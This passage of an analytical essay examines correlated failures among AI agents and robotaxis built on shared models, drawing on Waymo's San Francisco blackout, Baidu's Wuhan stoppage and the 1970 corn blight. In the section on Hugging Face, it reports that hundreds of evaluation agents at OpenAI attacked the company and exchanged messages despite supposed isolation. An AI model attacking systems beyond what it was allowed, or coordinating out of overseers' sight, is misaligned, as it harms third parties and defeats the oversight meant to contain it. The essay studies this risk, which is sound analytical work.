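The worked example favors scattered exposure by assuming that the developer takes the first failure seriously. One strange booking among 10,000 agents could easily look like a customer's mistake. If the developer investigated only one failure in a hundred, the repair would begin after about a year on average, and the flaw would cause around 100 failures instead of 3. That is still far fewer than 952. Scattered exposure loses its advantage completely only if nobody ever repairs the flaw.

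Near misses might make up for some of the missing failures under common exposure, but organisations often ignore them. An agent may, for example, start to book an impossible connection and then correct itself, or a person may stop it in time. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises a study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai of more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterwards. A year later they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. They learned poorly from near misses and small failures.

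In 2002, for example, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. The following year, the same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. NASA then interviewed more than 200 people and produced a 4,000-page report.

This evidence weakens the case for scattered failures as well as for near misses. Madsen and Desai found that the magnitude of a failure affects how well organisations learn from it, and one enormous failure is harder to overlook than three small ones. But Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen advises organisations to learn from smaller, less costly mistakes. Everyone can see whether a rocket launch failed, but an AI developer depends on customers to notice and report mistakes, which probably makes small failures even easier to miss.

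The example also assumes that agents meet the situation either all separately or all at once, but many real events reach only some of the agents. The next table keeps one model and an average of 100 failures a year before repair, and varies only the number of agents each event reaches.

| Agents reached by each event | Average wait for the first event | Chance of an event in ten years | Expected failures in ten years |
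|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 days | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 10 | 37 days | Almost 100% | 12 |
| 100 | 1 year | Almost 100% | 102 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 63% | 633 |
| 10,000 | 100 years | 9.5% | 952 |

Most of the benefit of learning remains if an event reaches 1 percent of the agents, and about a third remains if it reaches 10 percent. Small versions of a trigger may also occur before the large one. Suppose one event reaches every agent once a century, and a local version of it reaches 100 agents about once a year. The local version then comes first 99 times out of 100, and the expected loss over ten years falls from 952 to about 200. Developers can create small versions of an update by rolling it out in stages, but they can't do this with a storm.

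Small failures help a company prepare for large ones only if they expose the same flaw. If a local fault makes 100 agents ask for help at once, the staff may handle every request without trouble. The company then learns nothing about what would happen with 10,000 requests, and it may even become more confident. This makes overload one of the hardest problems to learn about gradually.

Repairs may also be less complete than in the example. If each attempt has an even chance of working, scattered exposure leads to about 6 failures instead of 3. When a repair doesn't work, another agent fails within days and the developer learns that the flaw is still there. Under common exposure, the trigger won't recur naturally for a century on average, so the developer has to recreate it to test the repair. That is easy with a date but hard with an unusual combination of weather, traffic and lost network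 connections.

Failing to repair some of the agents matters more when failures are scattered. If a tenth of the agents stay on an old version, they keep failing about 10 times a year, adding roughly 100 failures over the decade. Under common exposure, leaving the same tenth unrepaired adds only about 5 expected failures, because a second event within ten years is very unlikely.

After a simultaneous failure, the developer knows the trigger and can protect every copy against it, but this helps only if the trigger returns while the model is still in use. If a new model with a new flaw replaced the old one every two years, scattered exposure would lead to about 15 failures over ten years and common exposure to about 990, out of the 1,000 expected with no repairs. Common exposure would lead to so many because the trigger would rarely return before the model was replaced.

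Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detecting failures afterward cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so firms and regulators must limit dependence on it beforehand. Their proof for irreversible harm assumes that reviewers can never stop the action in time, and they concede that the result weakens if reviewers sometimes can. The conclusion also seems too strong for mistakes that people can undo, such as a bad booking, if enough staff are available to undo them.

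General lessons can outlast a particular model. After one large failure, a developer may add a new kind of test or design a fallback that doesn't need a human. But people forget these lessons. The launch study found that organisations lost 11 percent of what they had learned in the first year after learning it. If that rate continued, less than a third would remain after ten years. Scattered failures would remind people regularly, but if a trigger came once a century, most of the people dealing with it would never have seen it before.

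## What has happened when real fleets met the same event?

The best-documented cases so far involve robotaxis, which are driverless taxis. The cars in a fleet normally run the same driving software, so they are copies in much the same sense as agents built on one model. They also share streets, data connections and remote staff. But driving software differs from a language model in many ways, so these cases are better evidence about shared fallbacks and overloaded people than about how often copies of a language model make the same mistake.

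### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, or 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the area, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running hundreds of robotaxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for a reply. Employees usually reply promptly, but during the blackout so many cars sent requests within a short time that a backlog formed, much as in the travel company's queue, and cars stood waiting at junctions that were already congested.

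The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis, and from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which carries the San Francisco Chronicle's account of the mayor's text messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars cross them without notable trouble. |
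| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and begins parking its cars or calling them back. |
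| 8:24 pm | The chief executive replies that all the locations are clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately" as the city went dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She may have meant nightfall, but otherwise her account is hard to reconcile with five quiet hours.

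Sources also disagree about how many cars stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also reports over 1,500 vehicles. Both apparently mistook stoppages for vehicles. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages but only 829 vehicles that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Even if all of them stopped, they averaged almost two stoppages each. Waymo hasn't published how many separate vehicles stopped.

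The commission counts a stoppage when a vehicle stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. The 1,593 stoppages therefore add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some of them had other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers, but the count also leaves out every wait of less than two minutes.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. That is more than four crossings for every recorded stoppage. The ratio may have been much worse for part of the day, because many of the crossings could have taken place in the afternoon, when staff were still answering quickly. An hourly count of crossings and stoppages would show whether it was, but Waymo hasn't released one.

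According to Waymo, over 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 manual retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two other cases. SFCTA puts the retrievals at 63 or more. Either figure is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

At a conference with the commission on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number of stoppages three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

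SFCTA reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

At the March hearing, the supervisors (San Francisco's elected legislators) wanted to know what Waymo's whole fleet would do in the next emergency. Waymo's representatives cited an 88 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco, compared with human drivers. That figure may well be right, but it is an average over ordinary days and doesn't show what the fleet would do in an emergency.

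### Why smaller outages gave no warning

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that "this strategy was effective during smaller outages". There is little reason to doubt this, and it helps explain why the company hadn't changed the protocol. When only a few lights fail, few cars request confirmation, someone answers each request within moments, and the check makes the crossing safer.

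As with the overload discussed earlier, these small versions of the trigger didn't expose the flaw, and meanwhile the fleet grew. Waymo says it is now refining the checks "to match our current scale".

Still, people outside the company had seen parts of the problem. Before California approved commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco's transportation and fire officials reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic, according to Fortune. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, recalls that a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport in late 2024. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis obstructing roads. So people had identified a city-wide emergency as a possible trigger, at least in outline, but nobody seems to have tested the full fleet against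 one.

### Too few operators, or the wrong fallback?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppages an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly called for the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

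The staffing figures give this some support. Waymo said in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. Goodall's estimate, discussed earlier, assumed five minutes per request. At that rate, 70 operators could answer 840 requests an hour, about one for each of the 829 cars in the affected area, if all 70 were on duty and handled no other city. But a simple confirmation might take only 30 seconds, which would let them answer ten times as many. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the time each one took, so it is impossible to say how short-staffed it was.

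The timing also supports Koopman. Signals had been dark for about five hours before the backlog formed, and Waymo could have withdrawn its cars during that time without changing any software. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo didn't because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic and Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

Smith is more concerned with what the cars do while they wait. In his view, a vehicle arguably shouldn't be classed as level 4, the grade for vehicles that can reach a safe state without human help, if it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

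On this view, the shared flaw was the fallback, even though it wasn't a bug. The cars did what their engineers intended, but they all tended to stay stopped in a junction when no answer came.

The two readings are compatible, since a fallback that depends on a prompt answer works only if the company can provide one, but they lead to different remedies. More operators or an earlier suspension would probably have prevented most of the trouble on 20 December. Neither would help much in an earthquake that also cut the mobile networks, because the cars could no longer ask for help or receive an order to withdraw. Smith speculates that the cars may have lost their connections during the blackout too, but Waymo's account of slow answers suggests that the connections mostly held. The fallback reading seems more useful because it covers more of the emergencies that might come next.

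San Francisco was also only partly a case of common exposure. The blackout affected all the cars in the area directly, but the stopped cars then held up traffic, and Waymo's filing lists congestion among the causes of further stoppages. Some of the failure therefore spread from car to car through traffic, without any messages between them, though how much is unknown. The commission asked whether other companies' robotaxis had also stopped, but Waymo didn't answer in its filing. The answer would be useful because those cars run different software on the same streets.

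### What Waymo changed

Waymo's fixes cover both its staff and its cars. The company now gets an internal alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. It has also given its hotline staff more training, become better able to add staff during major incidents, and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, but its representative wouldn't commit to that at the hearing.

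The largest change is to the confirmation checks, and one update brought it to every car within weeks. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. A car in that region then doesn't "even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal, according to product director Chinmay Jain (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

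The change also carries a risk. Waymo had the checks because somebody there thought the cars might misjudge a dark junction. If they do, no human will now catch the mistake during a large blackout, when thousands of crossings take place within hours. Waymo's cars have crossed many dark signals successfully, so the change may be worthwhile. But a human confirmed some of those crossings first, and Waymo hasn't said how many.

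The fleet has since met other events that affected many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie contacted the state about the cars' contribution to the jam. Better handling of dark signals did not help in this case, and the fireworks, unlike the blackout, were scheduled in advance.

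On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Waymo's response looks more like the early withdrawal that Koopman recommended, but it is weak evidence about the next blackout because storms are usually forecast. Waymo had also had trouble with flooded streets in Georgia and Texas that May, which may be why it withdrew early this time.

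### The Wuhan stoppage

Traffic police in the Chinese city of Wuhan announced that, starting at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, a number of robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the police's preliminary finding was a system malfunction. Passengers got out safely, nobody was hurt, and the police were still investigating the cause.

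The number of cars is slightly less certain. According to The Standard, a traffic officer said in a video published by the news outlet The Paper that at least 100 were affected. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police investigation, while a later Chinese commentary gives 80 to 100. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so this was probably only part of the fleet. The reports don't explain why the other cars were unaffected. They may have been parked, connected differently, or running another version of the software.

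Passengers' accounts suggest that Apollo Go's support was overwhelmed too. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Others were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Wang (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

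The explanation most relevant to this subject is unofficial. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities, at a time when Baidu hadn't issued a statement on the cause. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this activated their "minimal risk strategy", which made them stop where they were, but it doesn't name a source.

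If the account is correct, Wuhan began as a provider outage, and the cars' fallback of stopping made it worse. Stopping is sensible for a single car that loses its connection on a quiet street, but on an elevated expressway it is dangerous even for one car, and a hundred cars stopping at once can close the road. In San Francisco the connection apparently worked but the answers came late, while in Wuhan the cars reportedly couldn't send requests at all. Both fleets stopped, although different companies had built their software. Koopman says that automated vehicles generally stop and request help when they are unsure, so the two companies may share this flaw simply because the whole industry considers stopping safe.

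A long record of ordinary driving gave little warning here either. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that Apollo Go had covered more than 240 million kilometres worldwide by October 2025, over 140 million of them without a safety operator. Over that distance, individual cars probably lost connection briefly many times, but cars across a whole city rarely if ever lost it at once.

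### China's response

The commentary reports that Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service from 1 April and that most of the cars were still standing under covers in July. China also halted new licences for level 4 vehicles, as Bloomberg reported in *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), so Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide couldn't expand either, even though their cars hadn't stopped. Companies could get authorisations again by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

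A week later, China issued its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the commentary, the draft submitted for approval in June says that when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must work out a reasonable response with its local systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. That would rule out both the fallback blamed for the Wuhan stoppage and Waymo's practice of having cars wait for an answer. This account of the clause is second-hand and concerns the draft, not the issued standard. The authorities were already working on the standard before the stoppage, so Wuhan may have influenced the clause without being the reason for it.

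Shanghai has more detailed rules for vehicles in its testing and demonstration programme. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that its author compiled with the help of language models, summarises the rules, which have been in force since 30 October. If a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. The default is one remote safety officer per vehicle, but with approval one officer may cover up to three. Waymo's ratio is one to 43, although the jobs may not be the same. Shanghai's ratio would make overload much less likely, but it would remove most of the savings from driverless taxis and would not help cars that had lost their connection.

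### Work zones: a flaw that appeared a few cars at a time

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows that a shared flaw has different effects when cars encounter its trigger at different times rather than all at once. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones and drove into them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes one such trip in May, when police chased a car through a work zone while the couple inside thought they were going to die.

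Waymo stopped freeway rides that month. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct their software, and its report to the federal regulator described more than a dozen incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July.

The repair didn't fix the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the other agency that licenses robotaxis, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, Popa (2026) quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions.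 Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo says the US 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

| | Dark signals | Work zones |
|---|---|---|
| How the cars met the trigger | Hundreds of cars within hours | A few cars at a time, over months |
| What earlier small cases showed | That the protocol worked | That the cars had a flaw |
| Size of the known failure | 1,593 stoppages in one day | More than a dozen incursions by June, then further ones in November |
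| How Waymo can tell whether the repair works | Simulation, drills or another large blackout | The next roadworks |

The last row is probably the most important. Roadworks are common, so about three months of renewed freeway driving were enough to show that the correction had failed, and the DMV could act before anyone was hurt. If Waymo's blackout update has a similar weakness, the company may not find out until another blackout affects a large part of a city.

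In some respects, this comparison makes scattered exposure look better than it should. In the worked example, the developer needed one failure and one week to fix the flaw, but here the flaw remained after more than a dozen incursions and a recall, and it was still putting road workers at risk seven months after the first incidents. The three cars near Burlingame also entered the same closure, so even these scattered incidents included a small common event. The comparison is also uncontrolled, and recognising every kind of roadworks may be a harder problem than handling dark signals.

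Two other flaws in Waymo's software came to light in the same gradual way, and each time a handful of incidents led to a correction for the entire fleet. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed stopped school buses. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions another recall of more than 3,000 because some cars had driven into standing water.

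### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Hundreds of similar agents did the same forbidden thing within three days, which may or may not have been a correlated failure. The agents shared a situation because they were all in the same evaluation. But they also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Most might have attacked anyway without hearing from anyone, or a few might have begun and persuaded the rest, which would be contagion. Either process could produce a count of 700.

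We can't estimate ρ from the count either. If each agent had independently had a 58 percent chance of joining, ρ would be 0 and we would expect about 700 of the 1,200 to join. If the agents tended to join in large groups, the count would vary widely between runs, but we can't see that variation in a single run.

About 500 agents didn't join, even though they came from the same developer, were in the same evaluation and had access to the same messages. They may have had different instructions or read different messages, or chance may have played a part, since a language model can give different responses to the same input. A model's weights therefore don't determine what every copy will do, even in a situation where most of them misbehave. To find out how much the messages contributed, somebody would have to repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment, with the agents truly isolated, and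 count how many still attempted the attack.

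## What do crop failures show about planting one variety?

Explanations of the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan involve some guesswork, because outsiders can't inspect the companies' software. Southern corn leaf blight, a disease that struck maize across the United States in 1970, is better understood. Biologists have traced the crop's weakness to a single gene, which most American maize carried for a reason unrelated to disease.

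### Why seed firms chose Texas cytoplasm

By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, grew only hybrids, which are crosses between inbred lines. To make hybrid seed, a firm planted two lines in the same field. Every summer, workers had to remove the tassels (the male flowers) from one line so that only the other could pollinate it.

*Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* recounts that in the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf of the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station found corn plants that produced no fertile pollen. The cause was in their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, which a seed gets from its mother. A seed firm could breed this Texas cytoplasm into any line it used as the mother, and then no longer had to remove that line's pollen-bearing tassels. Genes from the father usually restored fertile pollen in the farmer's crop.

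Seed firms used Texas cytoplasm widely from the early 1960s because it made seed cheaper to produce. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 percent of the maize grown in 1970 contained it.

The gene that makes the plants male-sterile, T-*urf13*, also makes them sensitive to certain fungal toxins, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, so any firm that bred in the sterility got the sensitivity too. For years this did little harm, because the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was a minor nuisance in the United States. Then a new form of the fungus, race T, appeared. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* reports that race T has about a million base pairs of DNA that the older race O lacks, and that some of this DNA lets it make a toxin. The toxin is deadly to maize with Texas cytoplasm, while maize with normal cytoplasm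 resists race T.

### Warnings in 1961, 1968 and 1969

Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, says the new race was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, but *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* says nobody had seen it before the epidemic. Perhaps researchers in the Philippines noticed that maize with Texas cytoplasm fell ill but didn't establish that a new race was responsible. Either way, American firms kept using the cytoplasm. The disease was already common in the tropics, so a report from there may have seemed irrelevant to Iowa.

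A much better warning came from Wisconsin. In the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), the plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls examining maize with unfamiliar symptoms in the autumn of 1967. The disease, which he and his colleagues named yellow leaf blight, spread in the cool, wet spring of 1968. In the seed firms' crossing fields, the mother plants had severe blight but the father plants beside them had very little. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, and the others were resistant.

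A different fungus causes yellow leaf blight, but its toxin affects exactly the same plants as race T's, through the same protein, according to JGI, a genome institute of the US Department of Energy. A local outbreak had therefore exposed the flaw that would matter in 1970, and a controlled experiment had identified it.

In the autumn of 1968, Worf presented these findings to a meeting of seed producers and suggested returning to normal cytoplasm in seed for vulnerable sites. The trade's chief distributor of inbred seed asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Other firms had been more helpful, but the trade as a whole didn't change its practice. Returning to normal cytoplasm would have meant paying people to remove tassels every year again, to protect against a disease that had so far been a problem mostly in Wisconsin.

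Race T may already have been in the Midwest by then. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reposted chapter from his 1985 book, describes ear rot on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa in the summer of 1968. Scientists took it for a combination of two known diseases, and the farms lost very little seed. It came back in scattered fields in late summer 1969, when firms were already growing the seed for 1970. Replacing the cytoplasm took at least one growing season, so only the 1968 warning came early enough to change the 1970 seed.

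According to Doyle, Iowa farmers later sued some 60 seed companies, alleging that company officials had known of the susceptibility before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) reject the common view that breeders and seed firms made a grievous error, and call the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology. Their view seems fair to the firms that adopted Texas cytoplasm, since Bauer says nobody knew about its susceptibility when breeders first put it into hybrids. It is less convincing for the two years after Worf's experiment.

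### The epidemic and its cost

The spring and summer of 1970 were unusually warm and moist in much of the country, and race T could produce a new generation every ten days. Doyle and Bauer give these dates:

| 1970 | Where the blight was | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Southern Florida | |
| By 18 June | All of Florida, most of Mississippi, and parts of Alabama, Louisiana and Texas | Corn Belt farmers had already planted. |
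| 1 August | Across the Southeast, with millions of acres ruined | The US Department of Agriculture was predicting a record harvest. |
| Mid-August | Iowa | Traders in Chicago panicked and exchanged a record 193 million bushels in one day. |
| Late August | As far north as Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario | The government opened its maize reserves. |

Between July and December, the official estimate of the average yield fell from 83.1 to 71.7 bushels per acre, or about 14 percent. Bauer puts the lost production, including damage from drought, at about 700 million bushels, or 15 percent. Balint-Kurti and Pataky give 16 percent, worth about $8 billion today. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives a higher estimate of 25 percent, and *Genetic basis of resistance to southern corn leaf blight in the maize* gives 20 to 30 percent. These higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the national yields,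 although good harvests in the north may have offset some of the losses.

Some people doubt that the 1970 blight deserves its reputation. A commenter quoted in *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post, once showed an audience at CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat research centre, about 70 years of changes in US maize yields without the dates, and nobody could pick out 1970. The blogger tried it and agreed that the year doesn't look extraordinary, but still blames genetic uniformity for the epidemic.

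Losses varied widely across the country. Some southern states lost more than half their maize, and on many farms whole fields were nearly worthless. Drought in the western Corn Belt and cooler weather in the north slowed the fungus. At least 85 percent of the national crop had the flaw, but only about 15 percent was lost. That loss reflects how far the fungus spread in one season, and the same seed could have produced a much larger loss in weather that favored the fungus more.

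### Many names, one hidden trait

American farmers planted more than one variety in 1970. That spring, Art Hooker of the University of Illinois wrote that firms used many inbred lines, so their hybrids varied genetically, but that the hybrids' cytoplasm was essentially uniform. AgWeb calls the statement prophetic.

Maize plants with the same hybrid name could have different cytoplasm. *Ear-Rotting Potential of Helminthosporium maydis Race T in Corn* (Calvert and Zuber, 1973) compared two strains of the hybrid Pioneer 3306, one with male-sterile cytoplasm and one with normal cytoplasm. A survey that recorded only names would have counted them as the same maize, even though race T affected them differently.

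The opposite mistake, treating similar plants as different, was more dangerous. Suppose farmers plant 20 hybrids on equal areas, and 17 of them have Texas cytoplasm. If we pick two fields at random, the chance that they grow the same hybrid is 5 percent, but the chance that both have Texas cytoplasm is 72 percent. For race T, the only difference that matters is whether the maize has Texas cytoplasm. Software products sold under different names can likewise run on the same base model.

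After the epidemic, scientists looked for similar dangers in other crops. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) found that hybrids on at least 71 percent of US maize land in 1969 were bred from six inbred lines. Two varieties covered 96 percent of the land planted with peas, and nine covered half the wheat land. These figures are more informative than a count of varieties, but they wouldn't have revealed the problem with maize, because the same inbred line could have either cytoplasm.

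A follow-up, the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, warns that a growing number of varieties is not a reliable sign of growing diversity. The number of wheat varieties grown in the United States rose from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984, but one study traced 400 American winter wheats to 74 ancestors. Even real diversity may not protect a species from disease. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a single fungus destroyed nearly all of them because they shared a weakness to it. Genetic tests can measure how similar two varieties are, but they can't predict how either will respond to an unknown disease.

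General similarity can still be a useful guide. In the 1970s, a researcher named Adams estimated the risk of bean epidemics from how similar the varieties were across 36 traits and how much land was planted with each. He concluded that pinto beans faced the highest risk, above all in Colorado and Wyoming. A rust fungus then destroyed 25 to 50 percent of the region's pinto yield in 1981 and 1982. This is only one successful forecast, and the National Academies don't report how the method performed elsewhere. Most growers had kept planting susceptible beans until the epidemic arrived. Years later, such beans still occupied 40 percent of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

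### How normal seed allowed a recovery

Researchers had worked out the cause of the blight by late summer 1970, and the remedy was to go back to normal cytoplasm. Breeders still had it because a male-sterile line can't pollinate itself, so keeping one going required a fertile version of the same line to supply the pollen. Firms could use these fertile versions as mothers, remove the tassels by hand, and produce much the same hybrids as before, without having to breed resistant maize from scratch.

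Seed companies still had to grow enough resistant seed. Several raised an extra crop over the winter in places such as Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but Doyle reports that by spring 1971 there was only enough for 23 percent of the nation's maize. Much of it went to the South, to form a barrier against the fungus. Firms sold the susceptible seed in states where the weather had held back the blight the year before. Midwestern farmers got blends that were supposedly half resistant and half susceptible, and one farmer complained that he couldn't find any plants without blight.

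The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970, yet the 1971 harvest set a yield record. In late August, less than 20 percent of the acreage in a Corn Belt survey had moderate or severe blight. Bauer mainly credits the weather, which let farmers plant early and then turned cool and dry from mid-July to mid-August. The resistant seed helped, but the 1971 harvest doesn't show how well replacing only part of the seed would have worked in a bad year.

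By 1972 the replacement was in place, and the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before, according to a keynote talk by Pataky (2020). *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* describes a 1974 outbreak in South Africa, after which breeders there also withdrew Texas cytoplasm.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Returning to normal cytoplasm removed one flaw from the crop. In a 2000 *Nature* paper, Youyong Zhu and colleagues instead tested whether mixing varieties could protect plants that remained susceptible. Farmers in Yunnan, China, grew a valuable glutinous (sticky) rice that was prone to blast, a fungal disease. For the experiment, they planted rows of it among rows of a shorter, resistant hybrid, and the researchers compared the glutinous rice in this mixed planting with glutinous rice grown alone.

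The trial began in 1998 and covered 3,300 hectares the following year, according to *Feet of clay*, another post on the blog that discussed the maize yields. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, whose scientists took part in the trial, reported that blast on the glutinous rice was 94 percent less severe in the mixed fields and that this rice yielded 89 percent more. By the end of the two-year experiment, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

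Less disease explains only part of the extra yield. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes that the tall glutinous plants may also have caught more light among the shorter hybrids. It adds that some combinations of varieties failed to control blast, and that farmers could easily separate the two kinds of grain because they harvested by hand. Mixing varieties would cost more where machines harvest the crop.

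By 2002, farmers were using the method on more than 200,000 hectares. *Feet of clay* takes this growth as proof that the method works. That is probably right, but policymakers were also interested in it, so official encouragement may account for some of the growth.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Much of the benefit in the rice experiment came from interrupting the spread of a disease, so it is a weaker argument for running agents on several base models than it may seem. Suppose that in a field of susceptible rice, each diseased plant infects three others. If only a fifth of the plants are susceptible and the spores land at random, each diseased plant infects 0.6 others on average. One diseased plant then leads to about 2.5 cases in total, including itself, and the outbreak dies out. If half the plants are susceptible, each diseased plant infects 1.5 others on average and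 the outbreak keeps growing. This may be partly why the blended maize seed disappointed the Midwestern farmer, although spores also blew in from other fields.

A blackout affects every robotaxi in the area directly, so a car with the flaw fails regardless of what software the cars around it use. Similarly, a frost would kill susceptible rice plants even in a mixed field. Diversity among agents can limit how many have the flaw, but it would also protect those that have it only where failure spreads from one agent to another.

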